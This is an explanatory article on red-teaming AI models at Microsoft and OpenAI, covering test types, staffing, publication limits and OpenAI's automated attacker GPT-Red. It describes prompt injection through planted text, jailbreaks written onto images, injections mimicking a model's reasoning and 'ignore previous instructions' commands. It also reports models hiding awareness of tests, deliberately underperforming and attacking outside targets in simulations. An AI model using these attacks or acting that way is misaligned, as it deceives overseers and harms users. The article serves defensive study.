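# Red-teaming at AI developers and the companies that deploy AI: scope, staffing and how much testing is enough

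## What red-teaming is and what a testing programme consists of

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In artificial intelligence the target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, or a product that runs on one. The attacker tries to make it do something its developer forbids, such as explaining how to build a weapon or leaking a customer's data. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in the US government's 2023 executive order on AI, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition is loose, and there is no settled standard that gives a more precise one. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project for a specification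 on AI red-teaming in April 2025, and the certification company SGS still listed it as under development in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. In its Cold War exercises, the RAND Corporation used blue for the United States and red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams work on the security of classified systems. The term has kept this sense in computer security, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation.

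AI developers took up red-teaming with few rules to follow. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) says that few standards existed for language models when the company began in mid-2022, so it hired crowdworkers and let them choose their own attacks. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) shows that by the following summer the company was turning to national security risks. Majumdar and colleagues think something was lost when the practice moved from the military to AI, because military red teams questioned a plan from its conception, whereas AI companies mostly look for faults in a model they have already built.

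### How it differs from other tests

A safety evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or will do under pressure. Red-teaming is one kind, and its mark is an opponent who adapts. Suppose an online shoe shop has a customer-service assistant that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use; the company that trained the model is the model provider. The shop could commission any of these tests:

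| Test | What the tester does | At the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Puts the same fixed questions to every model and scores the answers by a fixed rule | 500 stored customer queries with known right answers |
| Capability evaluation | Measures how well the model performs a task when set up to do its best | Can it work out the refund due from a returns policy and a messy order history? |
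| Expert probing | Tries realistic cases from a specialist's own work and judges the help | A consumer lawyer takes it through ten disputes and rates its advice |
| Penetration test | Tries to get round the security features of an application or network | A security tester goes for the order database through the web server and may never open the chat |
| Red-teaming | Hunts for inputs that make the system misbehave, changing tactics as it resists | A tester keeps altering a story until the assistant refunds shoes nobody bought |

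The penetration-test row follows NIST's *penetration testing* entry in the same glossary. The other categories are less clearly separated. A capability evaluation often takes the form of a benchmark, and companies use the labels inconsistently. Ahmad and colleagues counted it as red-teaming when scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological protocols. A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) called similar work expert probing and kept "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also notes that red-teaming becomes hard to distinguish from a safety benchmark once a program generates and scores thousands of attacks.

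A system's measured risk depends on the type of test, and red-teaming does not always produce the higher score. In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested three chatbots with scripted prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use, and scored each from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Based on trained annotators' ratings, a travel planner scored 0.72 on five scripted questions but 3.52 when red-teamers tried to make it state falsehoods. A meal planner scored 6.30 on eight scripted prompts but only 3.74 under red-teaming. Its scripted prompts added one dietary restriction after another, which may have been harder for it to handle than anything the red-teamers tried.

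### The model, its safeguards and the product

Testers can test the bare model, the model with its safeguards, or the finished product with all the tools and data the deployer has connected to it. For the bare model, they often use a helpful-only version, which the provider has trained to answer every request, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help: refusal training, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate automated systems that screen inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block them.

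A flaw can exist at one of these levels and not at the next. The shoe shop's model, on its own, might write a convincing scam email, but customers will never encounter that flaw if the shop's filter blocks every topic except shoes. If the assistant also reads incoming mail, someone could send a complaint with a hidden line telling it to approve a refund, and it might obey. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Testing the model alone could not have exposed this theft, because the model alone cannot issue refunds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that components that are safe individually can combine into a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

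Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, shows how much a model's behaviour can differ between the programming interface and a finished product. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 58% of cases (give or take 14 points) when testers used the programming interface with no further instructions, and in 96% (give or take 6) in Anthropic's own chat product. The product begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, which Anthropic had rewritten to improve the model's behaviour in such conversations. A deployer who builds a helpline on the programming interface does not get that prompt, and so starts from the 58% figure.

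The extra layer does not always help. On child-safety conversations, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored lower in the chat product (85% ± 4 points) than without it (92% ± 3 points), though the two ranges just meet at 89%. Fable 5 refused 0.49% of harmless requests in the product, compared with 0.01% without it.

### One exercise from start to finish

The shoe shop's exercise begins with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want and what means they have. Ahmad and colleagues summarise this as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The shop chooses a petty fraudster who has one afternoon and no access to its code. It then defines the scope: which version is under test, which harms count and what is off limits. Security teams write this down as rules of engagement before they start. AI teams seem to be less strict about this, or at least to report it less.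 Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on security red-teaming and found no AI paper that reported a pre-engagement stage.

The threat model then guides the choice of testers. The shop wants someone who has investigated refund fraud and, if it sells abroad, someone who can attack the system in Spanish.

Red-teamers can test an early checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved partway through training, or the live product. An early checkpoint lets them see raw abilities while there is still time to act on them, but it will not behave like the version on sale. Testing the live product shows how that version behaves, but customers already have it by then. The choice of interface also matters, since a programming interface lets testers run scripts, while the ordinary chat window keeps them closer to what a customer would do.

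Testers usually begin an attack by hand. Anthropic's 2024 overview describes experts who probe in an ad hoc way, learn which inputs work and then have a language model generate hundreds or thousands of variations. Evaluation awareness complicates testing, because a model may recognise that it is under test and change its behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

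Much of the judgement in red-teaming goes into grading. Someone has to decide whether an output broke a rule, and sometimes no rule exists yet. They also have to decide how severe the failure is. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting or operating a model that get past its safeguards. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it unlocks, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A universal jailbreak, one method that unblocks most or all of a class of prohibited tasks, gets the highest score for breadth. The rating also depends on what other tools can do at the time. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but rates zero now that every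 scanner detects it.

To repair a weakness, a developer can retrain the model, adjust a classifier, rewrite the system prompt or remove a tool. Ordinary software bugs often need only a small code change, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise putting layers of defence around the model and making attacks harder. The retest should repeat the old attacks, try new ones against the repair, and check that honest customers still get their refunds. Finally, someone outside the red team decides whether to release the system. Ahmad and colleagues want the thresholds for this decision to come from outside the company. If no threshold is set in advance, almost any result can be judged good enough.

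### Who does the attacking

In-house staff can start testing earliest and see what the company will not show outsiders, but they also share the company's assumptions and its interest in releasing the product. Contractors bring experience from many clients. Domain experts, such as virologists or fraud investigators, can judge whether an alarming answer would work in practice, which a skilled jailbreaker often cannot do.

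Crowds offer variety, whether they are paid crowdworkers, contestants in a public competition, or members of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matter most for weapons and other security risks, because much of the expertise is in government. These institutes are third-party evaluators, organisations outside the provider that test its models, whether or not the provider pays them.

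Automated red-teaming replaces the human attacker with software. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attacker model writes the prompts, the target model responds and a judge model decides whether the attack worked. These tests are easy to repeat, but every mistake the judge model makes affects the score.

These groups find different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the factors that can significantly change the outcome. Recent research has begun to sort past exercises by who did the testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), for example, separates expert red-teamers, domain experts and crowdworkers.

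### Four ways to count the effort

Red-teaming reports give the size of the effort in people, hours, attempts or calendar days, but seldom in all four. The figure that most affects what a determined tester will find is the attacker budget, which is the number of attempts or hours of work the test allows.

The number of attempts is perhaps the least standard measure of testing, although it looks the most exact. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports a public competition in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, about 3%. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, ranked the models by successes per chat, and a chat can contain one message or forty. By that measure, the weakest model's failure rate was 6.49%. Two models joined late and faced fewer attempts. In its pilot, NIST counted sessions,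 each with one tester using one application, and asked red-teamers afterwards how many attacks they had tried.

The number of attempts in a test cannot be converted into a number of testers or hours. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts overnight with barely an hour of human work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and each model failed at least once. That averages some 600 attempts per participant, but a few participants may have made most of them. A hundred hours from one tester also differ from an hour each from a hundred testers, because the single tester can spend the third week building on what failed in the first. The number of calendar days limits the time for repairs and retesting.

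*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies the mismatch using invented rates. In its example, an attack campaign draws harm out of a dangerous model nine times in ten and out of an acceptable one once in ten. Fixed prompts produce the same harm once in 1,000 prompts in the dangerous model and once in 2,000 in the acceptable one. At those rates, a single campaign that finds no harm is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts. The number of prompts equivalent to one campaign depends on how sharply each test separates safe models from unsafe ones, and none of the four counts measures that.

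### Enough for which claim, against which attacker?

Safety assurance means evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so how much testing is enough depends on the claim being made. If the shoe shop claims only that ordinary customers rarely get a wrong refund, a good sample of ordinary conversations is enough, and red-teaming adds little. To claim that a bored teenager with tricks from a forum cannot get free shoes, the shop needs a few days of testing by people who know those tricks. The same claim about an organised gang with its own software and months to spend is much harder to support, and a week in which testers found nothing would be very little evidence for it.

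Providers face the same problem with higher stakes, since a test that finds no universal jailbreak may still miss many narrow ones. Kaur says a result depends on the model, the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and changing any of the last four changes the number even when the model stays the same. Sometimes the sensible response is to make a narrower claim. The shop may never be able to test against the gang, but it can require a member of staff to approve any refund above the price of one pair of shoes.

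## Microsoft: one in-house team for more than a hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, building on groups that already attacked the company's other software. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems. Its work grew when Microsoft began putting language models into its products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, SC Media reported. About three-quarters of the products were therefore built around a model.

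The pace has risen since then, to 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). If these counts use the same definition as the paper's, and the team worked evenly through 2024, more than half of the operations in the paper date from that year, and the team carried out only about ten a year before that. The team now also works on agents that remember things between conversations, because an attacker can plant false memories in them, and on ways to detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase switches on) in models that anyone can download.

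It is hard to tell how much work an operation involves, because Bullwinkel and colleagues give no staff hours, headcount or length for any of them. A hundred operations a year means starting about two a week, which could reflect a large team or many short tests. The paper's 26 authors are a rough hint at the team's size, though some may work elsewhere in the company. Microsoft had a team of "dozens" test Bing Chat before its release, but they may not all have belonged to the AI Red Team either.

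### How the team describes a test

The team records every attack under the same headings, whether the problem is a stolen password or a cruel answer from a model. One of the paper's case studies, of a video-processing application, shows how this works.

| Heading | What it records | In the video case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An AI application that accepts and processes video files |
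| Actor | The person the testers play | A hostile user |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the method used at each | Scan the services behind the application, upload a specially made video file, then watch the replies for details of internal resources |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, which let outsiders make the server send requests for them |
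| Impact | The harm that could follow | The attacker reaches internal resources and gains privileges meant for others |

This flaw, known as server-side request forgery, is older than generative AI. It was in ordinary software next to the model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. Where possible, the team also matches its tactics and techniques to two public catalogues of attack methods run by the non-profit MITRE, which makes its findings easier to compare with other people's.

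The actor need not be hostile. In another case study, the testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm, to see how a chatbot responded. In a third, they played an average user of an image generator and asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's sex. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when someone has worked to extract it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

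When planning a test, the team starts at the bottom of the table, with the harm the system could do where people will use it, and works back to the ways someone could cause that harm. This saves effort. For example, a small model may not understand instructions written in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. The same model may need much more testing if it summarises patients' records than if it helps people write stories.

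### Which products it tests, and who repairs them

Microsoft's AI Red Team cannot test most of the company's AI releases, and it concentrates on technologies that are new and could have a large impact. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about 25 for every operation the red team carried out in 2025. This ratio is rough because the two periods overlap by only six months and one operation can cover several products, but the red team clearly tests only a small minority of releases. For the others, employees answer a few factual questions about the product, and the answers determine which safety requirements it has to meet.

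Even for a sensitive product, the people who built it do much of the testing. Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send emails and manage calendars across a company's Microsoft account. The AI Red Team helped identify its main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the product's developers then ran custom evaluations of how well it resisted them. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures, so the claim is hard to assess. The human effort was larger for Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries judged the product, which also went through automated tests and some targeted red-teaming.

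In 2024 Microsoft's review and red-teaming programme covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every release of Phi, its family of small models, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft screens the most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It runs these at several points in training, again before deployment, and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier-level ability then gets a deeper assessment, including adversarial testing for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

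Microsoft also tests models it did not train. When it added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its products in August 2025, it announced that its AI Red Team had tested the reasoning model. The team found that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model so far against attacks that included writing malware and automating fraud. This is weak evidence about GPT-5 because the announcement includes no scores, number of testers or length of test, and Microsoft began selling access to the model the same day. OpenAI has its own testers, but Microsoft evidently thought it worth checking the model again before building on it.

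The red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. In the video case, the product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation matters more in the long run because it also limits the damage from future flaws in FFmpeg. Dividing the work this way means the red team never has to grade its own repairs, but its findings are only useful if another team has the time and will to act on them. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, an open-source tool that should help with this. It lets developers turn a red-team finding into a test that runs automatically whenever they change the product, so they notice if an old flaw comes back.

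### Simple attacks, automated tests and human judgement

Much academic work on attacking AI uses gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift the model's output. The attacker uses them to search for an input that produces the output they want. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which few commercial products allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked at least as well. One model that could read images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the same requests on a picture. The paper also cites a study of 100 web pages that seemed to have evaded an automated phishing detector. The scammers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

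This is probably the paper's most useful lesson for anyone with a small testing budget. It suggests that a few days with people who know the common tricks are worth more than a research project on exotic ones. But it rests on the team's experience, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not count how many operations succeeded with simple methods and how many needed more. Combining simple attacks can also take skill. In one operation, the testers used hand-written prompt injections to discover a system's internal functions and then to produce a script that ran them, and finally extracted users' private data.

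Testers working by hand can try only a fraction of the possible attacks, so the team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, and released it as open-source software in 2024. A tester starts with an objective, such as getting a chatbot to write a scam message. PyRIT can supply prompts for that objective, have a language model write variations, convert them into other forms, send them to the target and score the responses. It also includes ready-made attack strategies, some spanning several turns of conversation, and can score images as well as text. Microsoft has since built it into Foundry, its platform for developers.

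Much of the benefit of automation comes from repetition. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. In the image-generator case, the team sent each prompt 50 times to see how often the pictures followed a stereotype. A person then labelled the sex of the people in every picture, so automating the prompts can still leave a lot of manual work.

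Automation is least reliable at scoring. PyRIT can use a language model as the judge, and in January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that this works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. For medicine, cybersecurity or weapons they turned to specialists, because neither the team nor a language model could tell how dangerous an answer was. Models have since become much better at judging technical material, but Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes work by the company's own researchers which found that common red-teaming metrics, and using one AI system to grade another, can still lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

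Testing across languages and cultures also requires people. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. All four languages are widely used and have plenty of text online. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result needs checking in languages with less online text, and that testers may have to redefine harm for different cultures.

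### Borrowing expertise

No in-house team can cover all of this, so Microsoft also uses outside testers. Over the year to mid-2026 it used ten outside firms for general risk assessment and red-teaming, and another eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026 it added the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the alliance consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists who can join the red team's tests when the team lacks a language or a technical skill.

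The gifts are small. NYU (2026) and Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, report $25,000 gifts to labs at New York University and the University of Washington. If all 18 labs received the same, the total was $450,000. In the United States, $25,000 is less than a year's pay for one researcher. The money comes without conditions, which helps the labs stay independent and follow their own questions, but it also means they should not be counted as 18 more teams testing Microsoft's products. The specialist network could add to the testing itself, depending on how many people join and how often the red team calls on them.

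### Raising the cost of attack

The paper's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Microsoft's experience after release supports this. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Of those cases, 28% were classed as "not a vulnerability", and some may have concerned products that the red team never saw. Others were serious. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records for signs of this, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the logging.

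Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think any amount of testing can make a system safe. They take their goal from computer security, where defenders try to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They think nothing stronger is possible, citing theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, however small, some long enough prompt will produce it. Training a model to refuse makes that prompt harder to find but doesn't rule it out. In practice, they use a "break-fix cycle", in which testers attack the system and developers repair it until it withstands a wide range of attacks. Several rounds are better than one partly because a repair can introduce new problems. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models for release this way.

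This suggests that a manager can stop testing once an attack would cost more to find than all users could take with it before staff notice. Suppose the shoe shop's testers need 20 hours to find a story that persuades the assistant to refund £100, and a fraudster values an hour at £30. Finding the story costs the fraudster £600, but the fraudster can reuse it and makes a profit from the seventh refund. Anyone who reads the story on a forum can use it with almost no effort. More rounds of testing and repair might double the search to 40 hours, but the fraudster would still profit from the thirteenth refund. A daily check for unusual refunds would probably prevent more losses and cost less.

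The rule also works only if attackers weigh the time and money an attack takes against what they gain. Someone who wants to build a weapon may spend almost any amount of either, and a bored teenager may enjoy the 20 hours. The distressed user in the paper's case study and the person who asks for a picture of a secretary aren't attacking anything. For users like them, the shop or the chatbot company needs to know how often the system fails in ordinary use, which the time and money needed for an attack don't show.

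Where the rule does apply, the time and money an attack takes are hard to measure and tend to fall. If testers break a system in 20 hours, an equally skilled attacker could probably do it in about the same time. If they fail, the company knows only that this team, with these methods, would have needed longer. Attackers can download PyRIT too, and a new model may find in minutes what took a person days. The paper doesn't give the hours or money spent on its own attacks, so readers cannot apply the argument to Microsoft's products. The argument is a good reason to keep testing and to put limits around a system, but a manager cannot use it to decide that a particular product has been tested enough.

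Microsoft has a more definite rule for its most advanced models. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, assessors rate a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and try to draw those abilities out with resources like those the relevant attackers would have. Microsoft then adds safeguards and retests until the rating is low or medium. It has committed to pause development and deployment if it cannot reach that level. This rule is clearer than the cost-of-attack argument because it sets out what happens when testing goes badly. But the thresholds between ratings are defined in words, so a good deal still depends on the assessors' judgement, and the framework covers only threats to national security and large-scale public safety.

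The manager of an ordinary product could still borrow the idea of matching the testers' resources to the attacker's, and write the figure down before testing starts. The shoe shop planned for a fraudster with one afternoon, but it would need more than one afternoon of testing, because many fraudsters can spend an afternoon trying and only one of them has to succeed.

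## OpenAI: outside experts, contracted assessors and automated attackers

Other companies, including Microsoft, build on OpenAI's models, so a weakness that OpenAI's tests miss can appear in many products at once. OpenAI has asked outsiders to attack its models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. It now also contracts with organisations that assess its most capable models, and it has trained a model to attack its other models.

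### Whom OpenAI invites, and what they get to test

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know where to expect new abilities. Those areas largely determine whom they invite. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. Ahmad and colleagues write that experience with misleading images and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3. The right mix of professions, ages, countries and languages also changes from model to model. The testers may be individuals, university groups or firms that sell red-teaming. They can widen the plan once they start work.

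OpenAI can give outside testers the model at any of four stages: with no safeguards, with some, with the full set just before release, or after release. Testing at each stage misses something. A model without safeguards has often had little of the training that makes it follow instructions, so it can be awkward to use and may seem less capable than it is. Testers may also spend days on faults that later training would have removed. A version with the full set of safeguards is close to what customers will get, but it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the live product.

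A tester may see several versions of a model. One person who tested GPT-4o told Sherwood News (*The crash test dummies for new AI models*) that they tried five or six versions over three months, with specific functions to check in each. That leaves two or three weeks per version, but it lets a tester check whether a fault from the last round has been fixed. Most of the four testers the outlet interviewed thought OpenAI listened and fixed what they found. One described the staff who ran the exercise as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

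OpenAI's instructions to testers depend on how much it already knows about the risks. When it wants to discover new ones, it lets people explore. Nathan Labenz, an AI researcher who tested an early GPT-4, got an email encouraging testers not to limit themselves to existing uses. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. For more structured exercises, OpenAI sets the subject, the kind of attacker and the form of the report in advance. Testers work through the programming interface, the ordinary product or a special platform that can show several answers to the same prompt side by side.

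### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Testers submit each prompt with the model's answer, a category, a severity rating and often their reasons for the rating. For some findings, OpenAI has to decide how the model should behave before it can write a test. When people tested GPT-4o's speech, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI decided that the assistant should use only its preset voices, and built a test that detects when it uses any other voice.

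OpenAI turned a few findings from testers of DALL-E 3 into a large test. The testers had found prompts that produced sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images that could spread misinformation, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more like them. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before passing it to the image generator, so the test checked that step. A classifier built on GPT-4 assessed whether the language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it enough to make it harmless. OpenAI could then repeat the test on later versions quickly and cheaply.

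A test like this is good at catching old faults that come back, but much less informative about new attacks. A developer that trains against the stored prompts can also raise the score without making the model much harder to break. OpenAI therefore still needs people to look for new faults, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that to get harder. Testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous as models get better at science, and each successful attack takes longer as models get better at resisting them.

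### Three kinds of outside assessment

For its most capable models, OpenAI also hires organisations with their own methods. In November 2025 it described three forms of this work. One is independent evaluation, in which the assessor runs its own tests on an early checkpoint. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, uses a test of practical virology, for example. OpenAI gives some assessors versions with fewer safeguards, and lets some read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Reading this reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, even when its answers alone might not.

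In a methodology review, assessors examine OpenAI's own tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. Because someone might retrain them to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI tried to do so itself to see how dangerous they could become. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI changed parts of the process on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting their other recommendations. The weakness of a review is that the assessors depend on OpenAI for evidence as well as access.

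In the third form, expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic work. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and for GPT-5, both released in the summer of 2025. Biology experts worked through their own scenarios from beginning to end with a helpful-only model. They scored how much it would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where it gave real step-by-step help and where it only summarised. This is more realistic than a multiple-choice test, but the score for novices is still an expert's guess about what a novice could do with the answers.

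OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to find out how well its products keep such knowledge from the wrong people. In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work was continuous and not tied to one launch, which probably makes the institute's testers more effective because they can apply what they learn from one set of safeguards to the next.

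### Who may publish the results

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. It says payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, though an assessor may still hope for another contract. Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

OpenAI has published excerpts from these agreements, and they are fairly strict. One lets assessors use their work for non-commercial research only if OpenAI first approves the publication in writing. It treats the assessor's own work, the terms of the contract and the outputs of any version that is not public when the assessor wants to publish as OpenAI's confidential information. An assessor who finds a serious fault in an early checkpoint, or in a helpful-only version, which OpenAI never sells, may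 therefore need permission to describe it even after the finished model is on sale. Another excerpt is looser, lifting most confidentiality after two years and letting researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from the public version.

The argument against prior approval is that an assessor who needs OpenAI's permission to publish cannot warn the public about something the company wants to keep quiet. Even if OpenAI never refuses a report, assessors may soften what they write to get it approved. Readers see only the approved reports, so they can't tell whether those are typical.

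OpenAI's reasons are confidentiality and accuracy. It shares unreleased models and other secrets with assessors, and would presumably share less if they could publish freely. Ahmad and colleagues add that publishing a new jailbreak can help people misuse a model. These are good reasons to let OpenAI remove a secret or correct an error, but weaker reasons to let it block a whole report. A contract could instead give the company a fixed period to ask for cuts, then let the assessor publish the rest.

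Some evidence suggests that OpenAI does not use its power to hide all bad news. It has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organisations that test advanced models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes unwelcome findings. Apollo recorded little misbehaviour in the model but did not consider this substantial evidence, partly because the model so often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The UK institute, a government body whose terms may differ, reported that Astra carried out malicious attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. However, outsiders cannot know how many findings went unpublished.

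Some testers want more independence from the developers. Leonard Tang, chief executive of Haize Labs, a testing firm that OpenAI was paying at the time, told Sherwood News that models need a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest".

### GPT-Red, the automated attacker

People cannot write attacks fast enough to train a model against them, so OpenAI has long tried to automate the work. It found that its early automated attackers either repeated known tricks or produced new ones that did not work. By December 2025, it was using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to protect the agent in its Atlas browser (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

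GPT-Red is a much larger version of the idea. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) took GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it to attack other models. They used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent products. Most of the training was on prompt injection, and some was on jailbreaks.

Each round begins with an ordinary task from OpenAI's existing training material, such as dealing with email. The system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly put text and gives GPT-Red a goal. If the target were the shoe shop's assistant, the place might be the body of a customer's complaint, and the goal might be to make the assistant send out another customer's address. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original text it may replace. It cannot change the shop's own instructions, because a real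 fraudster could not either.

GPT-Red then drafts an attack, tries it on the target, looks at what the target did and revises the draft. Often it also sees the probability the target assigned to each word of its response, which can show that a failed attack nearly worked. It can repeat this a limited number of times before it submits a final version. The practice attempts don't count towards its score.

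To grade an attack, a mixture of ordinary code and language models first checks that it is valid, for example that it has the right format and length. An invalid attack earns no reward. Without this check, GPT-Red could win by changing things that no real attacker controls. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it into the task and the target continues working. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target sends out the address. The target earns one if it ignores the attack and also finishes the job. It has to finish the job because an assistant that refused to read any email would be safe but useless to the shop.

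Jailbreaks are harder to grade because an answer can be slightly or very harmful, so the system uses a scoring guide to measure how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. It also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new.

Both models then learn from the result, and the next round begins. As the target gets better at resisting one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Early in training, its attacks were just commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that looked like the target's own reasoning, and the target acted on it. OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

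In early experiments against a single target, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many targets at once. In one experiment, they took the attacks that had worked on one of nine models and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to find each model's particular weakness.

### How good an attacker is it?

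OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, none of which GPT-Red had seen in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of this gap probably comes from the chance to rehearse. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without practice, and much better when it could try its attacks on the target first. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider, which the comparison did not test because the competition supplied the scenarios.

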